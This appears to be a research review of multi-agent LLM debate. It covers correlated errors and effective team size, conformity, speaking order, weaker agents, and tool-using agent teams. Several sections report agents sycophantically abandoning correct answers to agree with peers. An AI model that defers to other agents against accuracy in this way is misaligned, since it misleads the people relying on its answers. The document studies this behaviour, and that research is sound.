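To find how many independent agents a correlated team is worth, score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One score has a variance of p × (1 − p), and any two scores have a covariance of ρ × p × (1 − p). The average of N scores combines N variances and N × (N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

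variance of the average = p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

For M independent agents, the variance would be p × (1 − p) / M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which is the ceiling for any team with that correlation.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.57 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
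| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.69 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 3.33 | 1.75 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.57, the second agent adds as much information as 0.27 of an independent agent, and the next 28 together add 0.44. Survey statisticians use the same correction when respondents tend to give similar answers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar limits for numerical estimates with related errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

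A rough formula converts effective team size into the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers:

accuracy ≈ Φ((p − 0.5) / √(p × (1 − p) / effective team size))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the formula gives about 87% for thirty independent agents and 61% for thirty agents with a correlation of 0.57.

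A larger effective team is not always more accurate. In the trap example, effective team size rises from 1.41 with three agents to 1.64 with nine, while accuracy falls from 60.8% to 60.2%.

### How correlation changes as the team grows

The table above keeps ρ fixed, but correlation may change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, modelled it as:

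ρ = c × N^(−β)

Here c sets the level of correlation, and β sets how fast it falls as agents join. Three kinds of growth follow:

- If β is 0, correlation stays constant and effective team size levels off at 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, effective team size keeps growing, but slowly, roughly as N^β / c. With β at 0.25, doubling a large team adds about 19%.
- If β is 1 or more, effective team size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

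The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data from 1913 show that output per person falls as a group grows.

The main experiment used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in teams of up to thirty. They answered 724 four-choice questions from difficult exam subjects (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 math word problems with numeric answers (GSM-Hard), and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Debates lasted three rounds, and every agent read all the other agents' answers. In a second condition, agents revised alone. In a third, the "noise" control, agents read answers to other questions instead of their peers' answers.

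They measured the variety of a team's final answers as 2^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the answers in bits. This effective number of answers is 1 if all agents agree and N if all N agents give different answers. If 30 agents split 24 to 6 between two answers, it is 1.65.

| Task | Condition | c | β | Effective answers, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
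| MMLU-Hard | Revising alone | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| MMLU-Hard | Noise | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| GSM-Hard | Revising alone | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| GSM-Hard | Noise | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 |
| GPQA Diamond | Debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| GPQA Diamond | Revising alone | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| GPQA Diamond | Noise | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.76 |

On GSM-Hard, thirty debaters produced about 1.8 effective answers, while thirty agents revising alone produced about 6, and the second number was still growing as teams got larger. The same contrast appeared with two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B.

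The curves' almost perfect fit is weak evidence, because effective answers per agent fall steeply in any team that mostly agrees. Predicting results for larger teams is a better test. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five Qwen agents predicted the number of effective answers in teams of seven to thirty with an average error of 5.5%. Assuming constant correlation gave an average error of 8.3%, so β improves the prediction slightly.

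The ceilings on multiple-choice questions are low partly because of the measure. With four options, a team can't give more than four effective answers. Accurate agents also agree even when their errors are independent. If each is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other three options, a large team gives only about 1.5 effective answers.

Five copies of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, were each right 87% of the time alone on MMLU-Hard, and together they gave 1.02 effective answers after debating. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that stronger models need fewer debating agents, but agents that are usually right would agree most of the time anyway. The researchers tested a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on its own, so their conclusion is still a prediction for teams of the strongest models.

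### What unrelated answers show about debate's gains

On GSM-Hard, agents that read answers to other questions stayed as varied as agents that revised alone. Debaters must therefore have become so alike because of what their peers wrote about the question, not because of the longer prompt.

Reading about the question did not make the teams more accurate, however:

| Task | One agent | 30 debaters | 30 agents revising alone |
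|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% |

Bertalanič and Fortuna found no statistically significant differences between debating and revising alone, and an equivalence test ruled out a gap of more than five points in either direction. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose by 16 points with debate and by 18 when agents revised alone. Adding voters without revision left accuracy about the same. They therefore attribute the gain to answering again rather than to reading other agents' answers.

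Two features of the prompts make this conclusion less general. Agents had to give their answer before their reasoning, so they first answered without working through the problem. That probably explains why a single agent got only 10% of the problems right and why a second attempt helped so much. The prompts also cut each peer's reply to 120 tokens, which left debaters little argument to check. Debaters that reason first and read complete solutions might learn more from one another.

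Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made a similar comparison with agents that reason before answering. Each team consisted of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. With Qwen and Gemma, debate had no clear accuracy advantage over revising alone for the same number of rounds. With Llama it did, mainly because revising alone made Llama less accurate. The finding that revision matters more than peers therefore holds for some models but not others.

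### Varied answers can hide shared errors

Agents can give thirty different answers to a question and all be wrong, so six effective answers are not equivalent to six independent voters. For GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured the correlation of correctness between agents, which is the ρ in the jury theorem. The last column below applies the formula for effective team size to this correlation.

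| Condition, 30 agents | Effective answers | Correlation of correctness | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.79 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Revising alone | 6.10 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| Noise | 6.44 | 0.71 | 1.39 |

By this measure, the large advantage of revising alone nearly disappears. Every condition levels off, and none reaches the equivalent of two independent voters.

A coding experiment shows the same gap. Ten agents that revised alone wrote the equivalent of 3.7 different programs, but their programs passed and failed the tests in the equivalent of only 1.2 different ways. The experiment had just 30 problems, so these numbers are rough.

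Variety among wrong answers still has some value, because the right answer can win with a small share of the votes when the wrong ones are scattered. It needs more votes to win if debate leads the wrong agents to agree on the same wrong answer.

Much of the correlation between agents exists before they debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a pre-debate correlation of correctness of 0.96 on MMLU-Hard and 0.92 on GPQA Diamond, which contradicts their statement that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction. At 0.96, thirty independently sampled votes are equivalent to 1.04 uncorrelated votes. The low sampling temperature and the answer-first prompts may have made the copies' answers unusually similar.

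Some questions are easy or hard for every copy, which raises the correlation even when agents don't influence each other. Adjusting for each question's first-round accuracy left a correlation on MMLU-Hard of 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after revising alone and 0.04 with noise. So debate adds dependence beyond what shared difficulty produces.

Batra and colleagues found the same loss of independence on questions where the three agents' first answers differed. After twelve exchanges, the three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that revised their answers alone. These figures correspond to correlations between agents of at least 0.90 with debate and at most 0.38 without it.

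In the paper's main test, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over a vote among the agents' first answers, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. The paper describes the vote as matched for computation, but debate used twelve model calls and the vote used only three, one for each first answer. Debate also raised the share of all questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with agents revising alone.

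Growing correlation between agents might explain why accuracy sometimes rises and then falls during a debate. Agents correct one another in early rounds, while they are still fairly independent, but later they correct less and resemble one another more. A lemma in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives an upper limit on a vote's error, and this limit loosens as effective team size shrinks. That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the error doesn't necessarily grow when the limit loosens.

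### Are more peers equivalent to more rounds?

Bertalanič and Fortuna also derived how the number of peers an agent reads, k, and the number of times it updates its answer, τ, affect agreement. Consider an agent that disagrees with the team's most common answer. Suppose nearly all its peers give that answer, and each has a probability *a* of winning the agent over. The agent resists all k peers with probability (1 − a)^k, and does so in every one of τ updates with probability (1 − a)^(k × τ). Disagreement shrinks by the same factor:

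final disagreement ≈ initial disagreement × (1 − a)^(k × τ)

Disagreement here means the share of pairs of agents whose answers differ. It depends on k and τ only through their product, k × τ, so reading four peers once has the same effect as reading one peer four times. If *a* is 0.1 and 20% of pairs disagree at first, about 13% still disagree afterwards in either case.

When N agents debate for R rounds and each agent reads all the others, it reads N − 1 peers in each of R − 1 exchanges, so the product is (N − 1) × (R − 1). The product is 4 for both ten-call splits in *MADIAVE*, two agents over five rounds and five agents over two, so the theory predicts similar agreement for them. With twelve calls, the product is 5 for 6 × 2 and 2 × 6, and 6 for 4 × 3 and 3 × 4, so all four debates should end with about the same amount of agreement.

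If both teams' answers have a correlation of 0.57, five agents are equivalent to 1.52 independent agents and two are equivalent to 1.27. Redundancy can therefore explain why the three extra agents add little, but it does not directly explain why two agents scored higher than five in *MADIAVE*.

One test of the product rule varied k and τ while keeping team size fixed. Among ten agents on GSM-Hard, agreement rose from about 0.5 at a product of 2 to almost 0.7 at a product of 12. Combinations with the same product differed in agreement by at most 0.06, which supports the rule on that task.

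It is much less clear that the derivation applies to 2 × 5 and 5 × 2, because those splits differ in team size. At a product of 12 on GSM-Hard, teams of thirty agreed less than teams of ten, scoring 0.59 to 0.63 against 0.66 to 0.69. The derivation also doesn't describe two agents that disagree, because they have no most common answer.

The rule fails most clearly when agents read many peers in a single exchange, as in the 5 × 2 case. On MMLU-Hard, agreement among ten agents was about 0.97 before any exchange. It was still about 0.97 after each agent read four peers once, but fell to between 0.86 and 0.89 when agents read fewer peers over several exchanges. The single exchange may therefore have changed almost nothing, and the drop after repeated exchanges contradicts the theory.

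Another possibility is that the 0.97 describes the first answers rather than the result of an exchange, since the paper numbers the updates from 1 to 6 in one place and from 0 to 5 in another.

The rule is also less accurate on questions with low initial agreement, where debate matters most. On GSM-Hard, combinations with the same product typically differed by 0.08 on these questions, compared with 0.03 on questions with high initial agreement.

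### Mixing models

If copies share errors because they are the same model, using different models should help. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested debates with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents on 200 questions per task:

| Task | Effective answers, 30 copies of Qwen | Effective answers, 30 mixed agents | Fitted ceiling, Qwen | Fitted ceiling, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.86 |
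| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 2.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.80 |

Mixing agents from different families raised the fitted ceiling on every task, but the measured gains were smaller than those ceilings suggest. Curves fitted to small mixed teams had an average error of 27% when used to predict larger teams. Agents from different families still agreed often (0.76 on average, compared with 0.82 within a family).

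More variety did not always increase accuracy. Thirty mixed agents scored 32.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 26.4% for copies of Qwen, but only 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, where copies of Qwen scored 57.9%. The mixed teams answered fewer questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 13-point gap on MMLU-Hard suggests that weaker members lowered accuracy more than the added variety raised it.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found larger benefits from diversity on seven tasks with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two agents with different models and different personas (assigned characters) averaged 67.7% in a vote, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. However, the 65.3% is an average over the three models, so the mixed pair may have done better partly because it included a stronger model.

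Their results also show that the benefit of mixing models doesn't depend on debate. When every agent had the same prompt, mixing models raised the best average score from 65.5% to 71.5% with voting and to 71.3% with debate.

Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams lose to votes among the same models. This is consistent with the finding that a mixed debate can beat a debate between copies of one model. Mixing makes the first answers less alike, and a vote uses that variety directly. Debate starts with the same variety but loses some of it as agents adopt one another's answers. Ferreira and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how capable the members were rather than on how much they differed.

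Giving agents different personas is a simpler way to add variety, but it has worked less well. Ferreira and colleagues gave copies of each model different personas, and even the most varied teams did worse on average than teams without personas. Three nearly identical personas did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the tasks. Making the personas more varied recovered some of the loss but did not make the agents' first answers disagree more.

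Yang and colleagues likewise found that personas alone barely changed the best average vote accuracy, from 65.5% to 66.0%. But adding personas to teams of mixed models raised it from 71.5% to 76.9%, so they may help some teams. Ferreira and colleagues found that varying the sampling temperature in votes among copies of one model changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

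## How can an extra debater make the answer worse?

An extra debater can strengthen a wrong majority, talk other agents out of right answers, or be weaker than the rest of the team. It also gives every other agent more to read. These effects can lower accuracy, whereas redundancy explains only why accuracy levels off as a team grows. The evidence is strongest for wrong majorities and for agents that give up right answers. Existing tests don't cleanly separate the effect of reading more from the influence of peers.

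### How more votes can lower accuracy

Suppose every question has two possible answers. Half the questions are easy, and each agent gets them right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and each agent gets them right 40% of the time. The agents vote without reading one another's answers:

| Agents voting | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
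| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

As with the trap questions in the previous section, adding voters makes whichever answer the agents favour more likely to win. Going from one voter to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on hard ones. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points on easy questions, because few errors remain there, and loses another 3.5 on hard ones.

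Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out the general result. If each voter is right with probability p, adding two voters to an odd number K changes the accuracy by:

C × (p × (1 − p))^((K + 1) / 2) × (2p − 1)

C is a positive number that depends only on K. The last factor makes the change a gain if p is above one half and a loss if p is below. The middle factor sets how fast the changes shrink as the group grows. In the example, p × (1 − p) is 0.09 for easy questions and 0.24 for hard ones, so the gains shrink much faster than the losses.

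Accuracy peaks where the gains and losses cancel out. If s is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of being right on easy and hard ones, the best number of voters is roughly:

2 × log((s / (1 − s)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)) / log(p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)))

For the example, the formula gives 2 × log(4) / log(2.67), or about 2.8, which matches the peak at three voters. It applies only to mixtures where accuracy rises and then falls. If agents are right 65% of the time on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, accuracy instead dips from 37.5% with one voter to 37.3% with three, then rises to 38.7% with five.

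Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall as they added replies to the vote with a real model, GPT-3.5, on 500 claims to fact-check. The model chose among four verdicts, so the right one could win with less than half the votes. On one claim, 67% of single replies were right, and a vote over many replies gave the right verdict. On another, 34% were right but 56% gave the same wrong verdict, so a vote over many replies almost always gave that wrong verdict.

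The losses from voting alone can be small. In the worked example, seven agents score 0.6 points lower than one. If the system breaks ties at random, two agents score the same as one, and five score slightly higher. With this mix of questions, voting could not explain why two agents beat five in *MADIAVE*.

### When an exchange does net harm

Reading other answers can also change what the agents believe. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before an exchange, *l* the share of those right answers that agents lose, and *r* the share of wrong answers that they repair. The accuracy afterwards is:

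a × (1 − l) + (1 − a) × r

The exchange lowers accuracy when:

a × l > (1 − a) × r

If 80% of the first answers are right, there are four right answers for every wrong one, so an exchange raises accuracy only if the agents repair wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they lose right ones. At 90%, they need more than nine times the rate, while at 50% they only have to repair wrong answers at a higher rate than they lose right ones. The same condition applies to a team's majority answer if *l* and *r* describe changes in the majority.

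### Agents that give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured these losses in teams of three. They combined GPT-4o mini with two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and ran 3 × 3 debates on 100 questions per task, five times each. The table compares the vote on the agents' first answers with the vote after the debate.

| Team | Commonsense questions | Exam questions | School mathematics |
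|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 1 of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
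| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions, even though the debate used nine calls and the vote used three. The scores have standard errors of roughly one to four points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The largest losses, of 7 to 12 points, are less likely to be.

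Wynn and colleagues found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right in both the first and second exchanges, though they chart these changes without printing the counts. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it.

That pattern fits conformity, the tendency to adopt the answer that most peers give, but it could also arise without social pressure. An agent is more likely to be the only one with the right answer on a difficult question, where its answer may be a lucky guess that would change if it tried again. The experiment did not test agents revising alone. In the test by Batra and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate when revising alone, so revision itself may have caused some of the losses in the teams with Llama.

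Wynn and colleagues also tried telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for right answers. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. A general instruction to be correct may do little if an agent can't tell which argument is sound.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between agents, meaning excessive agreement with peers at the expense of accuracy. They ran debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had GPT-5 mini rate how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. On commonsense questions, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers during a disagreement. The two measures overlap, though, because the rating prompt covers whether an agent changed its answer to match the others.

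Changing the agents' instructions gives more direct evidence. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from instructions to put accuracy first to instructions to please the other agents. In debates between two copies of Qwen on commonsense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% and was lowest when both agents had the most agreeable prompt. The largest gap between the best and worst prompt combinations was 5.9 percentage points, on MMLU-Pro with one Qwen and one Llama. That gap probably exaggerates the effect because it compares the extremes of many combinations.

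Xu and colleagues used a similar method in their teams of one stronger and two weaker agents. When the stronger agent spoke last, prompting it to be more agreeable lowered the team's accuracy by 5.1 points, while prompting it to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Both figures are averages over ten teams and four benchmarks, so they are good evidence that giving in too easily can reduce accuracy.

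More conformity doesn't always come with a larger team, however. In Yao and colleagues' debates, three copies of a model were less sycophantic than two, and also more accurate:

| Model and task | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 66.5% | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU-Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, commonsense | 85.5% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
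| Llama 3.3 70B, commonsense | 85.0% | 83.7% | 84.5% |

The third agent used extra calls and also made it possible for two agents to outvote one. When a judge chose between the answers of two Qwen agents on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 71.1%. Much of the two-agent team's disadvantage may therefore have come from disagreements it couldn't settle, rather than from sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues also found that agents became more sycophantic in later rounds. They recommend stopping after two or three substantive exchanges.

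### Adding a weaker agent

A weaker agent can lower accuracy through its vote even if no other agent reads its answer. In Wynn and colleagues' results on exam questions, replacing two of three GPT agents with Mistral lowered the accuracy of the vote over first answers, before any debate, from 81.4% to 65.8%, a loss of 15.6 points. Debate then lowered accuracy by another 7.0 points, so most of the loss came from the weaker votes.

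With only one Mistral agent, the first vote was 82.8% accurate, so the two GPT agents usually outvoted it. The debate then lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, which is within the margin of error. All the teams had three members, so these results measure the effect of replacing a stronger agent with a weaker one, not of adding a weaker agent as a fourth.

Debate can also help a stronger agent's correct answer prevail when weaker agents outnumber it. On school mathematics, debate raised the accuracy of a team of one GPT agent and two Llama agents from 88.4% to 92.8%. The team with one of each model gained 5.6 points on exam questions. In both cases, the agents changed more majority answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

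Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in mixed teams with votes among the same models. Debate scored 2.9 points lower than voting in teams with one middling and two weak members, and 2.2 points lower in teams with two middling members and one weak one. In teams with two strong members and one weak one, it scored only 0.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Replacing one model in a team of three strong models with a weak one lowered accuracy with debate from 93.7% to 91.7%. It also lowered the accuracy of an independent vote from 93.2% to 92.2%, so about half of the two-point drop in debate would have happened without any exchange between the models.

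Weaker agents can still help in a debate, and even a majority of them doesn't always lower a stronger agent's accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' test, the stronger models averaged 62.3% alone and the weaker ones 41.3%. Teams of one stronger and two weaker agents reached 66.4% even in the less favourable speaking order. These teams used twelve calls instead of one, so the gain doesn't show that the weaker agents were worth the extra calls.

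### How speaking order changes influence

If agents speak in turn, an extra debater can do more harm when it speaks before a stronger one. Xu and colleagues looked at questions where the stronger and weaker models gave different answers on their own and the team ended on one of those two answers. The team chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first, but only 58.8% when it spoke last. This helps explain why teams were 2.3 points more accurate when the stronger model spoke first.

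The bias toward early speakers probably builds up during the debate. The second agent responds to the first agent's answer, and the third reads both that answer and a reply it may have influenced. When a stronger agent speaks last, the two weaker ones may already agree.

Giving the stronger agent more influence helps only up to a point. When Xu and colleagues made it less agreeable, its influence rose to 68.4% and the team's accuracy rose to 68.1%. When they also made the weaker agents more agreeable, the stronger agent's influence rose to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weaker agents sometimes had the right answer and needed to defend it.

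No agent has the advantage of speaking first in the standard protocol, but the order of the replies in the next prompt can still matter. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others in which replies placed later in the prompt had more influence on the outcome. This is compatible with an advantage for the first speaker, because speaking first changes what the other agents write, while reordering finished replies changes only how an agent reads them.

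### Does reading more replies cause harm by itself?

If each reply an agent reads has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance of reading at least one wrong reply rises from 30% with one peer to 76% with four. The chance of reading at least one correct reply also rises, from 70% to 99%. Extra peers help only if the agent can tell good arguments from bad ones.

The control by Bertalanič and Fortuna separates some of these effects by having agents read answers to unrelated questions, matched in length to the replies in a real debate. On mathematics, these agents performed about the same as agents that revised alone, so a longer prompt was not harmful in itself. The result also held for a model about four times as large.

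But the prompts weren't very long. Each reply was cut to 120 tokens, so even an agent with 29 peers read only about 3,500 tokens of their text. Unrelated answers are also easier to dismiss than a plausible but flawed argument about the right question. The control separates the length of the text from its content, but it doesn't show whether an agent follows that content because many peers agree or because it fails to spot the flaw. Testing that would require varying the quality of the arguments while keeping the number of peers behind each answer fixed.

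Very long prompts lower accuracy when they overflow the context window. In Ferreira and colleagues' most extreme case, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token window. This would happen even if the agents ignored one another.

Huang and Caragea attribute the weaker results of large teams in *MADIAVE* to redundant replies that confuse the agents. This confusion could involve both conformity and reading load. Problem drift may also lower accuracy in long debates, but it depends more on extra rounds than on extra agents.

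### Why some debates repair more answers than they spoil

Several studies found the opposite of Wynn and colleagues' result. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one. If about 80% of the first answers were right, as in their single-agent tests, the agents lost about 5% of their right answers and corrected about 38% of their wrong ones. The correction rate was then nearly eight times the loss rate. Breaking even required only four times, because right first answers outnumbered wrong ones four to one.

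Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones at every team size, with a net gain of about 8 points on GSM-Hard. A single agent got only 10% of those problems right, so wrong answers outnumbered right ones nine to one. An exchange could therefore raise accuracy even if agents were several times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. In fact, agents were more willing to adopt a right majority answer than a wrong one.

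These gains show that debate can improve an agent's answers, but neither study found debate more accurate than making the same number of calls without discussion.

Whether debate raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on the type of question. In Wynn and colleagues' test, all ten teams lost accuracy on commonsense questions, while six gained on school mathematics, even though most teams started with higher scores on mathematics and so had more right answers to lose. Debate probably worked better there because agents could check the arithmetic. One of the commonsense questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". Agents can argue for either answer but can't settle the question by calculation.

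The effect of debate also depends on the models. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams gained 1.8 points on commonsense questions after the first exchange, so debate doesn't always do harm on this kind of task. Many of their models are newer than those Wynn and colleagues tested, and some reason at length before answering. Yao and colleagues found that Llama was more sycophantic than Qwen, even though it was the larger model.

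The balance also depends on how often the right answer starts in the majority. Suppose three agents face the mix of easy and hard questions from the voting example, and any agent in the minority always joins the majority. On easy questions, this raises the agents' average accuracy from 90.0% to 97.2%, because the minority agent is usually wrong. On hard questions, it lowers accuracy from 40.0% to 35.2%, because the minority agent is right more often than wrong.

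These are the same numbers as in the voting table. A larger team makes such an agent follow the favoured answer more reliably, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

The same example shows why a unanimous answer is less reliable after a debate than before it. Three independent agents agree from the start on about half the questions, and those answers are right 78.5% of the time. If the minority then joins the majority on all the remaining questions, disagreement no longer marks the doubtful answers, and the team's unanimous answers are right only 66.2% of the time.

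Agreement can mislead even without a debate. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes-or-no questions, sampling each model 25 times per question. They tried a majority vote and four other ways of combining the answers, including giving more weight to confident ones. None consistently beat a single answer, even with 25 times as many model calls.

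On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, single answers from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. More votes can't fix the result when the models choose the wrong answer this often. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as chance.

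When a question has only two options, all the agents that get it wrong give the same answer. But wrong agents can also agree on open-ended math problems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Some of this agreement doesn't come from shared knowledge. The researchers gave models strings of random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models were correlated, by as much as 0.35. Shared habits, such as a preference for one letter, might explain this, so the result may not apply directly to real questions.

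The study is also limited by its small samples, with only 35 to 100 questions per benchmark in the main comparison, and by direct-answer prompts that asked for just "yes" or "no", which left models little room to reason. Voting did help in some cases, such as on factual questions, where it raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. The results show that agreement is unreliable but can still be useful.

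*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small models confidently agreed on false claims. How the agents were connected had little effect on what the group concluded. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Agreement is more informative when the agents make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a large Qwen model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one by consensus across different models. On seven benchmarks, this scored 0.5 to 20 points higher than a plain vote among the same candidates. The researchers attribute the gain to less correlated errors. The method uses extra calls to judge the candidates, so the results don't show that consensus beats voting on an equal budget. They do suggest that agreement between different models can carry information that agreement among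 copies of one model lacks.

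## What changes when agents use tools and work through many steps?

When a task takes many steps, a team that shares a fixed budget may leave each agent too little to finish its work. The debates covered so far mostly avoid this problem because they use exam questions, which a model can answer in one reply. An agent that repairs software or researches a company has to search, open files, run commands and react to the results. Teams tend to do well when the work divides into separate parts and badly when each step depends on the one before.

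### How a shared budget thins each agent's work

Suppose a task takes ten steps in a fixed order, each step uses 400 tokens, and the budget is 4,800 tokens. A single agent finishes with 800 tokens to spare. Three agents that split the budget equally have 1,600 tokens each, enough for only four steps, so none can finish alone. They could pass the work along, but every handover uses tokens and may lose details.

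If the task instead has three separate parts of three steps each, plus a final step that combines them, the same three agents can finish it. Dividing the work saves time but not tokens. The team will therefore score higher than one agent only if its members search more widely or keep better track of their own parts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best of late 2026. A journal version appeared as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The five structures were:

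- a single agent, with up to ten steps
- three agents that work separately, after which the system joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote
- three agents that debate as peers for three rounds, with up to three steps each per round
- three agents directed by a lead agent
- a hybrid with a lead agent and some messages between peers

The table shows average success rates for three of these structures. The column for separate agents is approximate because some of its figures come from rounded percentage changes.

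| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Peer debate | Relative change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 60.9% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44% | 49.4% | −5.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35% | 32.2% | −6.5% |
| Sequential planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17% | 33.2% | −41.5% |

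The relative changes make small differences look large. On software repair, the 5.4% loss is 2.8 percentage points. Each model attempted only 20 tasks, and the averages amount to 94 solved attempts for single agents and 89 for debates, out of 180 each. A difference of five attempts could easily be due to chance. The 26-point gain on financial analysis and the 24-point loss on planning are much too large to be due to chance.

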